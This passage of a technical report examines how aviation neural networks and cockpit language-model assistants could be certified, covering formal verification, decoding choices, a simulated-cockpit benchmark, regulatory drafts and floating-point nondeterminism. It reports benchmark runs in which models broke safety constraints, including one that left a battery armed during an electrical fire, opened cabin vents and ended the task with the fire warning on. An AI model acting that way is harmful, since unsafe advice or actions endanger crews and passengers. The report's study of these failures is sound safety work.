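Even testing every pattern would not be enough. The input (0.5, 0.5) turns both units on and gives y = 1, so a test engineer could cover the fourth pattern with it and still miss the violation at (2, 2). Researchers have proposed coverage measures based on how units activate. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel list some of these in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems* but say the measures need more analysis before anyone can match them to assurance levels.

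Nearly every run of a neural network executes every line of its code, and an unintended function consists of how particular numbers combine. Full coverage therefore can't show that the tests have exercised the network's behaviour, though it can still show that the surrounding code has no dead branches, such as a forgotten routine for a missing camera signal.

### An airport-sign reader, from level D to level C

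Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel tried their approach on a hypothetical system that reads airport signs from a camera while the aircraft taxis. They chose it because the same network could be used at several levels. They assign level D if the system only reads signs aloud to the pilot, level C if it can brake the aircraft at a "do not enter" sign, and level B or A, depending on the type of aircraft, if it guides an aircraft that taxis itself.

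For the level D version, they wrote requirements in words. For example, the network had to process a 128 × 128 pixel image within 100 milliseconds and detect signs with an average precision above 95%. They trained an existing object-detection design, YOLOv2, on images from a flight simulator. They kept 30% of the final 500 images for testing and added about 50 real frames from cockpit videos on YouTube. Average precision on the combined test set exceeded 99%. They concluded that the project could meet every level D objective, though they ran the tests on a PC and left the checks on an aircraft computer to conventional methods.

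The 99% figure is weak evidence of the network's performance. The test set was small, and the team repeatedly reviewed failures on test images, made corrections and trained again. EASA warns that this may invalidate a test set, because the developers start to fit the network to it. The team said it wanted to demonstrate a method rather than qualify a product, and the result is useful for that purpose because the level D objectives do not require anyone to explain the network's individual weights.

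Level C does. Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, in *Runway Sign Classifier*, responded by adding a second network that differs from the first in almost every way they could arrange:

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Design | YOLOv2, one stage | Faster R-CNN, two stages |
| Core | 19 layers | 50 layers |
| Software | MATLAB | Python |
| Training images | FlightGear simulator | X-Plane simulator |

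Different people developed the two networks. A monitor compares their outputs and accepts a result only if both networks detect the same class of sign in roughly the same place. To compare the locations, it divides the area where the two predicted boxes overlap by the total area they cover together. If the ratio is below 0.32, the monitor marks the output as invalid.

The argument for level C is that a hidden error in one network does no harm unless the other makes a matching error at the same moment. Civil practice already allows designers to build a level C function from two sufficiently different level D channels. Each network then has to meet only the level D objectives, which it can. The team examined 23 additional objectives and reports meeting 14 directly and covering four by testing the model instead of the final code. It justifies the remaining five by the two-network design, although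 its line-by-line analysis relies on that design for only four. Those four are statement coverage and the three "No" rows in the table of objectives.

At level C, the team left the traceability problem unsolved and argued that the system could do without traceability if the two networks fail independently. The evidence for independence is thin. The paper gives no figure for how often both networks are wrong together. The team chose the 0.32 threshold to keep the system available more than 95% of the time, not to reach a target for missed errors. Two identical boxes, one shifted sideways by half its width, have a ratio of 0.33 and would pass.

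Both sets of training images also had to meet the same written requirements, so a gap in those requirements would affect both networks. For instance, the listed times of day include dawn, morning, afternoon and dusk, but not night.

The team did restore a kind of traceability for the data. It tagged each image with the requirements it serves, such as "fog" or "10 to 12 metres", and a tool then charts how many images support each requirement. The chart can reveal, for example, that no images show snow, but it is less good at revealing missing combinations. The requirements name three airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day, and three ranges each for distance, camera height and sideways offset. That makes 1,296 combinations, of which the 500 FlightGear images could cover fewer than half.

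No authority has approved this system. The authors leave the self-taxiing version at levels B and A to future work.

### A cruise-altitude network that the FAA accepted

Collins Aerospace has gone further with a regulator, though with a less demanding function. Its Recommended Cruise Level, a level D network that suggests cruise altitudes, replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues. The FAA approved the network's issue paper under special project number SP06883WI-Q. The issue paper applies to several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum performance standards for particular kinds of equipment.

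Evans reports that Ford told the conference the function was not a new capability and that Collins's goal was "to test the certification path itself". Collins worked with the FAA for over a year on a function it could already perform without a network.

The case disproves the claim that authorities will never accept a neural network. It is much weaker evidence about opacity, which is hardly an issue at level D. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023), a presentation by a Collins researcher, describes level D software as a "black box" that developers test against its requirements, with no objectives covering unintended functions.

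The older algorithm probably also made the evidence easier to produce. Engineers can run it on any flight and compare its answer with the network's. Similarly, when a network imitates an accurate model, EASA allows all of its test data to come from that model. Developers of a sign reader have no such reference and must label every image.

### Proving a property for every input

Testing the two-unit network at a few points missed the case where both inputs were high. A formal proof covers every input in a stated range. The engineer writes down the property, here y ≤ 3, and a tool searches for an input that violates it. If the tool shows that no such input exists, the property holds.

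The search is possible because a ReLU network is made of straight pieces. Once the on/off pattern is fixed, each unit either passes its sum on unchanged or outputs zero, and y becomes a simple linear formula:

- With both units off, y = 0, so y cannot exceed 3.
- With only unit 1 on, y = x₁, which is at most 2.
- With only unit 2 on, y = x₂, which is also at most 2.
- With both on, y = x₁ + x₂, which exceeds 3 at (2, 2).

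The tool would report (2, 2) as a counterexample. If the inputs could not exceed 1.5, the last case would give at most 3, and the engineer would have a proof for every pair of values in the range, including pairs nobody tested.

Checking all 2³⁰⁰ patterns this way is infeasible. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method that avoids checking most of them. It builds on the simplex algorithm, a standard way to solve sets of linear inequalities. Reluplex at first lets some units break the ReLU rule, then repairs them one at a time, and splits the problem into "on" and "off" cases only when repairs keep failing. It also narrows the range of each sum as it goes. If x₁ could only lie between 0.5 and 2, for example, unit 1 would always be on, which would rule out half the patterns. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the units was enough to settle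 the rest.

They tried it on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The original design looks up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified avionics. Researchers had replaced the table with 45 networks that need less than 3 megabytes in total. Each has 300 ReLUs and scores five possible instructions: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, including these:

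| Property, simplified | Result |
|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a set limit | Holds in 41 networks; no answer in time for 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score | Holds in 1 network; fails in 35 |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the network never advises "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Each version holds in 42 networks |
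| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn | Holds in the 1 network checked |
| With large vertical separation, the network never advises a strong turn | No answer in time for the 1 network checked |
| With large vertical separation and "weak left" as the previous advice, the network advises only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | Fails in the 1 network checked |

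The proofs for the first property took about four and a half days of computing, and finding the failure in the last row took about 11 hours. The failure was a real disagreement with the original table, which simulations had also shown, and the plan was to fix it by retraining the network.

For the 35 failures in the second row, however, the researchers decided that the behaviour was acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice and may do so even when the other aircraft is far away. Here the engineers had written down the wrong property. A proof tool checks only the property it is given, so people still have to decide whether that property captures what safety requires.

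Katz and colleagues also tested whether small changes to an input could change the network's advice at five arbitrary points. At one point, a change of 0.05 in the scaled inputs could change the advice, but they proved that a change of 0.025 could not. At three others, no change of up to 0.1 altered the advice. They could prove this stability for all inputs at once only on small networks. Their tool used rounded arithmetic for speed, so they don't claim that its answers are strictly guaranteed. It is also unclear whether a proof would still hold given the rounding in the aircraft's own computer.

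In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019) used Reluplex on a network for a notional collision-avoidance system and found thousands of inputs that led to unsafe advice.

Cofer reports a similar check of a Boeing collision-avoidance network using Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. Boeing had trained this network by trial and reward in simulated encounters, so there was no table of correct answers to compare it with. As expected, the network always turned its own aircraft away when both aircraft flew in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart. But Marabou also found cases in which the network did not turn away from an approaching aircraft at exactly the minimum allowed distance.

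This network had already flown in a controlled trial with two light aircraft. The failures probably occurred because simulated encounters seldom reached that exact distance, so the network had little training there. Marabou's search did not depend on how often a situation comes up, so it could find failures that a flight trial would probably miss. The engineers could then add the counterexamples to the training data.

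Checking each piece of advice separately does not show whether an encounter will end safely, because a series of individually acceptable advisories might lead to a collision, while a single bad one may not. Julian (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, therefore combined limits on the network's outputs with a model of how the aircraft move, and proved that whole encounters end safely. The proof assumes limits on how the aircraft can manoeuvre, and relaxing them can allow unsafe encounters. *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air-to-Air Collision Avoidance* (2023) similarly reports that five of the 45 ACAS Xu networks kept the aircraft safe in every scenario the researchers proposed.

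Network size is the main obstacle to wider use. The verification problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) calls exact verification intractable beyond a few thousand units. EASA's 2024 text calls formal methods promising for checking robustness but says they appear limited to local evaluations, meaning small regions around chosen inputs.

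### Checking every entry in the table

When a table already specifies the right answer everywhere, engineers can check the network against the whole table. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, did this for simplified, open-source systems related to ACAS X. They ran each network on every entry in its table and stored the entries it got wrong in a smaller table. In use, the system looks in the smaller table first and runs the network only if it finds nothing there.

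| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Share of entries the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks and stored errors together | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

For comparison, the original table is estimated at about 4,096 MiB. The stored errors take up nearly all of the vertical system's memory, and a more compact file format could reduce that memory to an estimated 20 MiB. A less accurate network would only need a longer list of errors, so safety does not depend on how well the network was trained.

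This addresses much of the worry about unintended behaviour, because at every point of the grid the system does exactly what the table specifies, whatever the weights mean. Christensen and colleagues argue that the system therefore satisfies, by design, EASA's objectives for requirements-based verification.

But aircraft are rarely on a grid point. The guarantee carries over to flight only if the system rounds its inputs to the grid or engineers separately show how it behaves between grid points. An earlier design that Christensen and colleagues describe took the second approach, using formal proofs over 304,000 small regions, but only for fixed aircraft speeds and a single time value. The full ACAS Xu system would need about 1.2 billion grid points for each part of the table, compared with 53,792 in the simplified version.

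### Behaviour without an explanation

Data requirements, learning assurance, formal proofs and exhaustive comparison all provide evidence of what a network does, but they don't explain why it does it. A critic could say that this misses the purpose of traceability. A reviewer who reads the line of code that compares an altitude with 500 feet understands why it will also work at 312 feet in conditions nobody simulated, whereas a thousand correct outputs from a network don't show why it would work in an untested case.

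Evans reports Ford's answer that Collins verifies each function by its behaviour and its effect on system safety, not by how engineers implemented it. Cofer goes further and calls the traceability objectives irrelevant to networks, because neither a weight nor a line of the code that runs the network represents a design choice. On this view, traceability is a means of finding missing and unintended functions, and other evidence can replace it if it finds them equally well. Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) seem to take a similar view in *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, a NASA report written to inform the FAA. They list traceability as useful evidence only "where applicable", alongside formal methods and checks on how well the data cover the requirements. They do not say how much evidence would be enough for each level.

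The reply is convincing when someone can state the correct behaviour in full. With the collision-avoidance tables, engineers know the right answer at every grid point, and they can learn more about unintended functions from a complete comparison than from a reviewer's reading of the code. Cofer suggests that networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs might eventually qualify even at level A, if they go through a full learning-assurance process and developers can justify the claim that they have no unintended behaviour.

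The case is much weaker for networks that process camera images. Nobody can define "a holding-position sign in fog" as a set of pixel values, so there is no complete property to prove and no table to compare with. Cofer expects such complex networks to fall short of the higher-level objectives for now. The missing explanation matters for these networks because test images are nearly all the evidence, and engineers have no independent reason to expect the same performance on images they did not collect.

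## Random word choice in generative cockpit assistants

Language models are as hard to trace as the networks in a sign reader or a collision-avoidance system, and most also use a random draw to choose each word. Designers can switch off the draw, which makes a cockpit assistant's advice repeatable but not necessarily correct.

### From scores to a word

Suppose a light aircraft has an electrical fire in flight and an assistant is writing out the emergency steps. It has just written "Standby battery switch:", and the next token will be a switch position. The handbook for the Cessna 172S calls for OFF. In this invented example, only three tokens have scores high enough to matter: 3.81 for OFF, 1.39 for ARM and 0 for TEST.

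The routine that picks the next token first converts the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, the sum runs over all the tokens, and T is a setting called the temperature. At T = 1 the exponentials are about 45, 4 and 1. They add up to 50, so the probabilities are 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. Changing the temperature changes the probabilities but not their order:

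| Temperature | OFF | ARM | TEST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69.1% | 20.6% | 10.3% |
| 1 | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 99.2% | 0.8% | 0.05% |
| 0.2 | 99.9994% | 0.0006% | Below 0.000001% |

A low temperature nearly eliminates unlikely tokens but does little to separate tokens with similar probabilities. Two tokens with probabilities of 50% and 49% at T = 1 still have probabilities of about 52.5% and 47.5% at T = 0.2.

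Many systems also discard unlikely tokens before the draw. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes two common ways to do this. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, while top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to more than p. With p = 0.95, OFF alone is below the threshold, so the routine keeps OFF and ARM, drops TEST, and rescales the remaining two probabilities to add up to 1. This raises ARM from 8% to about 8.2%. Truncation protects against bizarre words, but it can keep a plausible wrong answer and make it slightly more likely.

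Finally, the routine draws a number between 0 and 1. Without truncation, a number below 0.90 gives OFF, one from 0.90 to 0.98 gives ARM, and anything higher gives TEST. Every later token depends on this choice, so one unlucky draw can affect the rest of the answer.

### A recorded seed makes the draw repeatable

Computers usually get such numbers from a pseudo-random generator, which does ordinary arithmetic on a starting number called the seed. A toy version multiplies the seed by 5, adds 3, takes the remainder after division by 16, and divides that remainder by 16. Seed 7 gives 38, then a remainder of 6, then 0.375, so the assistant writes OFF. Seed 12 gives 63, then 15, then 0.9375, so the assistant writes ARM, and it will do so every time the seed is 12.

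The seed s is therefore another input. What looked like a random draw from p(y | x) becomes a fixed function,

y = f(x, s),

and the output is repeatable again, at least in principle. In practice a replay also needs the network to compute the same probabilities, and Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes how hosted models can give varying outputs even with sampling switched off. Joshi and colleagues note that OpenAI lets users set a seed but promises only "mostly consistent" results.

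Recorded seeds are most useful after something has gone wrong, because an investigator can use them to reproduce the advice the crew saw. They don't help predict that advice beforehand. A designer could install the same seed in every aircraft, but the choice would be arbitrary, since a seed that gives OFF here may give a wrong word in the next emergency. Choosing the seed that passes the most tests would only fit the seed to those tests.

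### How often two runs agree

At T = 1, two runs with different seeds both choose OFF with probability 0.90² = 0.81. They both choose ARM with probability 0.0064 and TEST with probability 0.0004, so they agree with probability 0.8168. If an answer has 20 such tokens, each drawn independently, the two runs match completely with probability 0.8168²⁰, or about 1.7%.

The calculation simplifies how real text is generated, where many tokens are almost certain and two runs continue from different texts once they have diverged. It still shows why a chatbot rarely repeats a long answer word for word, even when one candidate is much more likely than the others at every step.

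Different wording isn't dangerous in itself. "Switch off the standby battery" and "Standby battery switch: OFF" tell the pilot to do the same thing, whereas replacing OFF with ARM changes one token and reverses the instruction. Joshi and colleagues separate three goals that people tend to run together:

- Bitwise determinism means that every run gives exactly the same output.
- Distributional reproducibility means that the possible outputs keep the same frequencies, though single runs differ.
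- Semantic stability means that the meaning or outcome stays the same while the words may change.

A pilot mainly needs the assistant's answers to keep the same meaning when the wording varies, and that meaning must be correct. Bitwise determinism helps engineers debug the assistant and investigators reconstruct what it did.

### Greedy decoding turns a rate into always or never

Greedy decoding skips the draw and always takes the most probable token:

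yₜ = the token w with the highest p(w | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁).

Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable word, works well for the standby battery. The correct word is OFF, and greedy decoding never produces the wrong word, ARM, which sampling produced in 8% of runs. But if the network had given ARM a probability of 52% and OFF 48%, greedy decoding would have been wrong in every run, while sampling would have been right in nearly half.

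Greedy decoding can turn an occasional error into a constant one when an instruction has several acceptable openings. Suppose an instruction could begin with any of 12 acceptable tokens, each with a probability of about 7.7%, or with one wrong token, with a probability of 8%. Sampling starts badly in 8% of runs, but greedy decoding starts badly in all of them, because the wrong token is more probable than any single acceptable one. If only one token were acceptable, with a probability of 92%, greedy decoding would remove the error. The numbers in the first case are extreme, but there are often many good ways to phrase an instruction.

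A language model that uses greedy decoding, like a frozen runway detector, is wrong on a fixed set of inputs. Testing any of these inputs once reveals the error, but if one goes untested, every crew that encounters it gets the same bad advice.

Greedy decoding can also reduce output quality. Joshi and colleagues cite findings that it tends to produce repetitive text, and that models solve more mathematics problems when they sample several solutions and vote on the answer. Voting can still be repeatable if the program draws its samples from recorded seeds, because the whole procedure is then a fixed function of the input and the seeds.

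### Testing against a set of acceptable answers

A requirements-based test needs a pass criterion. For the landing-gear alarm, the criterion is one expected result, but for a sampled answer it has to be the set of acceptable outputs, A(x), defined earlier. Somebody must decide what belongs in that set before the test begins, or reviewers will be tempted to accept whatever reads well.

*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows how to write such criteria for aircraft emergencies. In its simulated cockpit, a language model acts as the monitoring pilot, reading instruments and setting switches while a human captain notionally flies. Its 73 tasks are based on the handbooks of the Cessna 172S and the twin-engined Piper PA-44-180. Each task lists conditions that must hold at the end and safety constraints on the whole run, but doesn't require one exact sequence of actions. One constraint,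 for example, bans letting outside air into the cabin before an electrical fire is out. Breaking a constraint counts as a violation even if the model later restores the switch.

Yuan and colleagues linked all 259 constraints to handbook clauses, the kind of traceability DO-178C calls for in tests. They also tested the criteria by requiring a program that did nothing to score zero on every task and a reference solution to get full marks without a violation. The method works because switches have a few known positions. Defining the acceptable answers to "Which airport should we divert to, and why?" would take much more judgment.

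Even with a good criterion, passing a test once is weak evidence that the assistant is reliable. In the standby-battery example, OFF is the only acceptable token and the assistant gets it wrong in 10% of runs. It would pass one test 90% of the time and three in a row 73% of the time. Testers would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in 100,000, they would need about 300,000 runs without a failure, and the result would apply only to this input.

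When the answer is a single choice from a short list, engineers can read the 10% directly from the probabilities the network computes in one run, instead of estimating it from many runs. For free text, they would have to add up the probabilities of every unacceptable wording, and there are far too many of them.

Zietsman's objection that engineers can't verify a sampling system by repeating tests is partly right. They can repeat any particular test if they record the seed. But each seed produces only one of the outputs the system might give in service, so they have to support a statistical claim about the rest.

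### Twelve models in a simulated cockpit

Yuan and colleagues ran 12 language models three times on every task at a temperature of 0.2. A run succeeded if it met every final condition without breaking a constraint. The best model, GPT-5.6-sol, succeeded in 72.6% of runs but succeeded in all three runs on only 53.4% of tasks. Across all the models, 30.6% of model-task pairs had both successes and failures.

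The simulated cockpit always responds to the same actions in the same way, so the variation must have come from the models or the servers that ran them. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of random sampling from those of rounding differences, so it doesn't show that sampling caused all of the variation.

Two models with almost the same success rate show how little repeatability reveals about safety:

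| | gemini-3.5-flash | qwen3.7-max |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that succeeded | 59.4% | 58.9% |
| Tasks on which all three runs succeeded | 42.5% | 50.7% |
| Runs that broke a safety constraint | 0.5% | 9.6% |

Someone choosing between the two models on consistency would pick qwen3.7-max, even though it broke safety constraints about 19 times as often as the other. When qwen3.7-max missed a condition or broke a constraint, it repeated the failure in at least one of the other two runs 88.3% of the time, the highest rate among the 12 models. Yuan and colleagues caution that this rate partly reflects how hard some items are.

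They also read through 557 failed runs by four of the models. The most common problem, in 54.4% of those runs, was inconsistent execution, which usually meant that a model skipped a step without giving a reason, although it had carried out that step in another run of the same kind of task. The second most common, at 39.1%, was stating a reason and then acting against the handbook. Failures with no visible reason were much rarer in the better models, falling from 526 in the weakest of the four to 114 in the strongest. The number of failures with a stated reason hardly varied with overall performance, ranging from 117 to 164 per model.

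A decoding method that fixes the output would make each unexplained omission happen always or never, so some would disappear. It would not correct a mistaken reason that a model gives in run after run.

One failed run, by deepseek-v4-pro, involved the same switch as the example above. During an electrical fire in the Cessna, the model wrote that "the standby battery should probably stay in ARM for normal operation" and left the switch there. In the simulation, the fire could not go out while the battery was armed, and the warning stayed on through five more checks. The model's explanation was that the warning might stay lit until a reset. The model then opened the cabin vents, restored electrical power and ended the task with the warning still on.

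The test was harsh in one respect, because the models had no access to the emergency procedures and had to recall them from training. A real assistant would presumably have the handbook, and newer models may do better anyway. But the tasks were discrete switch settings in light aircraft with no time pressure. The results are therefore little evidence of how an assistant would perform in a fighter, where it might have to deal with threats and weapons as well as system failures, and where the pilot may have only seconds to judge its advice.

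Other evidence on civil assistants is more limited. In *Pre-Flight*, Brooker and Hughes (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions about aviation operations. The best model scored 82.7%, up from roughly 75% in early 2025. Aviation professionals scored about 95% in a small, informal quiz at a conference. Brooker and Hughes present such testing as a precondition for using language models in operations that are not safety-critical. *LeRAAT* (2025) describes an advisory tool connected to the X-Plane flight simulator. The tool looks up passages from aircraft manuals, which a language model uses to write a recommendation for the pilot. Professional pilots have tried it in an initial evaluation.

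### Whether a single answer hides uncertainty

Joshi and colleagues object to deterministic output on principle. They argue that a language model computes a probability distribution, and that reducing it to one answer conceals how uncertain the model is. They report that tests with a single deterministic answer understate rare, dangerous outputs, and that models that look perfectly reliable on standard prompts often fail when the same request is worded differently.

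This is persuasive as advice to testers. Greedy decoding displays OFF whether its probability is 0.999 or 0.51. A tester who saw only the displayed word would have no warning that, in the second case, a small change in the input might change the output to ARM. The tester could find the difference by sampling many times, looking at the probabilities or rewording the request.

It is much less persuasive as an argument for sampling in flight. The pilot sees one answer, and a randomly drawn ARM looks the same as one with a high probability. Sampling would reveal the uncertainty only if the pilot asked again and compared the replies, which nobody should have to do during a fire. Designers who want the crew to know about the uncertainty can display "undecided" when the leading candidates have similar probabilities, which the network also computes under greedy decoding.

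A token's probability measures how likely the model rates a word in that position, not whether the advice is correct, so a false statement can have a very high probability. A probability can also be low only because several wordings would fit. "Turn" and "switch" might have nearly equal probabilities when the instruction itself isn't in doubt. A designer would have to show by testing that low probabilities go with wrong advice.

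A reasonable compromise is to sample widely during development to find rare bad outputs, then use greedy decoding in flight. The team would still have to run its formal tests on the greedy version, since that is the one in the aircraft. Joshi and colleagues add that determinism makes a known exploit work reliably. This would be a concern in a fighter, whose opponents might learn which inputs mislead its assistant, but sampling would only make the exploit less reliable, not remove it.

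### What each control leaves unsolved

| Control | What it achieves | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | Removes the random draw | The most probable answer may be wrong, and then it is wrong every time |
| Logged seeds | Investigators can replay the draw | The log prevents no errors |
| Fixed output format | Every output is a valid command or field | A valid command may be the wrong one |
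| Selection from approved text | Crews see only text that people have reviewed | The model may pick the wrong passage |
| Independent check of the answer | Blocks answers that break a stated rule | No rule may cover the error |
| Use only in functions without safety effect | Limits the harm | Crews may rely on the output for something else |

A fixed format is enforced by setting the probability of every token that would break it to zero before the draw. This makes the output easy for other software to read, but the model can still choose the wrong switch position, because OFF, ARM and TEST all fit the format. Yuan and colleagues' cockpit rejected any command that did not fit its interface, but models still broke safety constraints with accepted commands in 296 of 2,628 runs.

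Selection from approved text constrains the model further, because it only chooses which checklist to display and never writes one. The possible outputs then form a finite list that reviewers can read in advance, which makes the pass criterion simple again. The model in *LeRAAT* reads the manual but writes the advice itself, so it could still leave out a step. The drawback of selection is that the assistant can't help in situations for which nobody has written a text, where a language model's flexibility might be most useful.

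One simple independent check is to ask the same model three times and take the majority answer. For the standby battery, this raises the chance of getting OFF from 90% to 97.2%. When ARM has 52% and OFF 48%, it lowers the chance of OFF from 48% to 47%, so voting helps only where the model is usually right. A separately written rule, such as "Keep the vents closed while the fire warning is on", doesn't have this weakness. That rule would have blocked one of deepseek-v4-pro's mistakes, however good the model's reasons sounded, and a run-time monitor could apply it in flight.

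A rule that blocks bad actions doesn't add missing ones. Of the 1,604 failed runs in the benchmark, two thirds achieved the critical outcomes but left other required conditions unmet. To catch those failures, a check would need the complete list of steps for the emergency, and a designer with that list could simply display it.

Restricting the assistant to functions that actually have no safety effect, such as finding a passage in the company's hotel policy, avoids most of the assurance problem. An assistant that suggests emergency steps might affect safety even if it is labelled "advisory only", because a busy pilot may follow the suggestion without checking it.

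### Where aviation regulators stand

European civil guidance does not yet offer a route to certification for generative assistants. EASA's 2024 concept paper classes large language models as "hybrid AI", a category it left for later issues. Unmanned Airspace reports that NPA 2025-07 covers supervised and unsupervised learning, and that EASA will later extend the framework to generative AI. The draft ED-324 covers only supervised learning. These documents do not ban generative assistants, but an applicant would have little published guidance to work from.

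Companies are exploring the field regardless. At an EASA-hosted event, the Lufthansa Group described how it is investigating a troubleshooting assistant based on a language model. Ryan reports that EASA's September 2026 conference included research on language models. Ryan also reports that Kairós, a cockpit system shortlisted for an award there, came with the assurance that "the pilot remains the decision-maker". That makes the pilot responsible for catching errors, so a safety argument would need evidence that pilots do catch them.

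### The draft rule for medicines factories

European medicines regulators have gone further and proposed keeping random outputs out of critical uses. PIC/S's *Annex 22*, a draft from July 2025, would add a section on AI to the EU's rules on good manufacturing practice. PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectors, held a joint consultation on the text with the European Commission. For uses that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, the draft allows only frozen models that, "when given identical inputs, provide identical outputs". It says manufacturers should not use models with probabilistic output, generative AI or large language models for these purposes. In less critical work, qualified staff must take responsibility for checking what such models produce.

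The draft excludes language models as a class, which does not quite follow from the definition. A language model with greedy decoding, running on a computer that always rounds the same way, would give identical outputs for identical inputs. The exclusion therefore rests either on the assumption that language models always sample or on some other objection to them.

Drapeau (2026) points out in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* that drug makers already validate processes that vary, such as potency tests on living cells, by setting limits on the variation and monitoring it. Drapeau's stronger objections are that buyers can't inspect a model's training data, so they can't show that their test cases weren't in it, and that a supplier may change a hosted model without their knowledge. A model's account of its own reasoning may also have little to do with how it reached the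 answer. These problems would all remain if the supplier switched off sampling. An aircraft maker could prevent unannounced changes by installing a frozen copy of the model under configuration control, but it would still face the other problems.

The final annex may not keep this exclusion. The European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026) reported about 1,300 comments on the draft and at first expected to publish the final version by the end of the year. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, a page for a workshop in June and July 2026, says the consultation suggested support for potentially allowing generative AI. The agency asked experts how the annex could accommodate probabilistic models, and whether some critical decisions should remain off limits whatever the safeguards. According to EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting in June, publication has moved to early 2027. The text was still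 a draft on 4 November, when the consultant Sachin Bhandari discussed it in *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (Pharmaceutical Online).

An example in Bhandari's article also suggests that relying on a pilot's review is risky. A client had an AI tool that rated the risk of production incidents, and the quality team approved each rating. Every rating looked plausible, and the reviewers noticed that one site never received a "high" only when they compared several months of results. The tool had learned from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging, so the words the tool associated with serious incidents were missing. A flight crew would be less able to notice such a pattern, since it sees only the advice on its own flights.

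Under the draft annex, manufacturers who test a model less because a person checks its output must monitor that person's training and consistency as they would for any manual process. Drapeau suggests measuring whether reviewers catch specific kinds of error, such as an altered fact or an invented reference, under realistic time pressure. An airline or air force could do the same in a simulator by planting a wrong switch position in an assistant's advice and counting how many crews follow it.

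## Rounding and computing platforms that change a network's output

Switching off sampling does not guarantee that a network repeats its output exactly, because computers round nearly every result they compute, and the rounding depends on the order of the steps. Ordinary double-precision arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits. In that arithmetic,

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but
0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1.

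Written out in full, 0.1 + 10²⁰ has 22 digits, which is more than the computer keeps, so in the first line it drops the 0.1 and the subtraction gives 0. In the second line, the two large numbers cancel before the 0.1 is added.

Computers store such numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent, as in 1.23 × 10³. This lets them handle very large and very small numbers, but they lose digits when adding one to the other. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, took eight numbers that add up to exactly zero, shuffled them 10,000 times and added them in each order. It got 102 different totals, all within 10⁻¹⁶ of zero.

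A unit in a neural network may add thousands of products. Changing the order of addition usually affects only the last few digits of the sum, which seldom matters unless the network's top two options have almost equal scores.

### What changes the rounding

Most large networks run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that divide work among many small processors called cores. Several cores often compute parts of the same sum. With atomic addition, each core adds its part to a common total as soon as it is ready. The hardware includes every part but doesn't fix the order in which they are added, so two runs of the same program on the same chip can give different totals.

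Most routines avoid atomic addition by splitting the sum in a fixed way. A routine might divide 100 numbers into five groups of 20, total each group, then add the five totals in a set order. The result is exactly the same on every run, though a routine that uses four groups of 25 may give a result that differs in the last digits.

How a routine splits its sums often depends on the batch size, which is the number of inputs the computer processes together. When there are many inputs, each core can work through whole sums. When there are few, some cores would be idle, so the software splits each sum among several. An input can therefore get a slightly different output depending on how many others the computer processes with it. A program is batch-invariant if its output for an input doesn't depend on the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied a row of numbers by a matrix on a GPU, first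 alone and then together with 2,047 other rows. The results for that row differed by up to 1,669, although rerunning either calculation gave exactly the same result. That difference is small for sums of 4,096 products of up to a million each.

Compilers can change the rounding too. Many processors can multiply and add in a single instruction that rounds once instead of twice, and whether a program uses it depends on the compiler. In decimal arithmetic with three significant digits, 1.23 × 4.56 = 5.6088 rounds to 5.61, and subtracting 5.60 leaves 0.01. Rounding only after the subtraction gives 0.0088.

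The size of these effects depends on the number format. FP32 uses 32 bits per number, 23 of them for the binary digits after the leading 1. FP16 and BF16 both use 16 bits, with 10 for those digits in FP16 and 7 in BF16. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Just above 1, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.0078 apart. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half that gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If they are added to 1 one at a time, each is less than half the gap, so the total rounds back to 1 both times. FP32 gives the same total in both orders.

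Processors also differ. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) explains that software libraries pick different routines for different GPUs. Each generation of Nvidia GPUs also rounds in its own undocumented way inside its tensor cores, the circuits that multiply matrices.

Some of these causes can make the output vary from run to run on one computer, while others only make two computers disagree:

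| Cause | Between runs on one computer | Between computers |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic addition | Yes | Yes |
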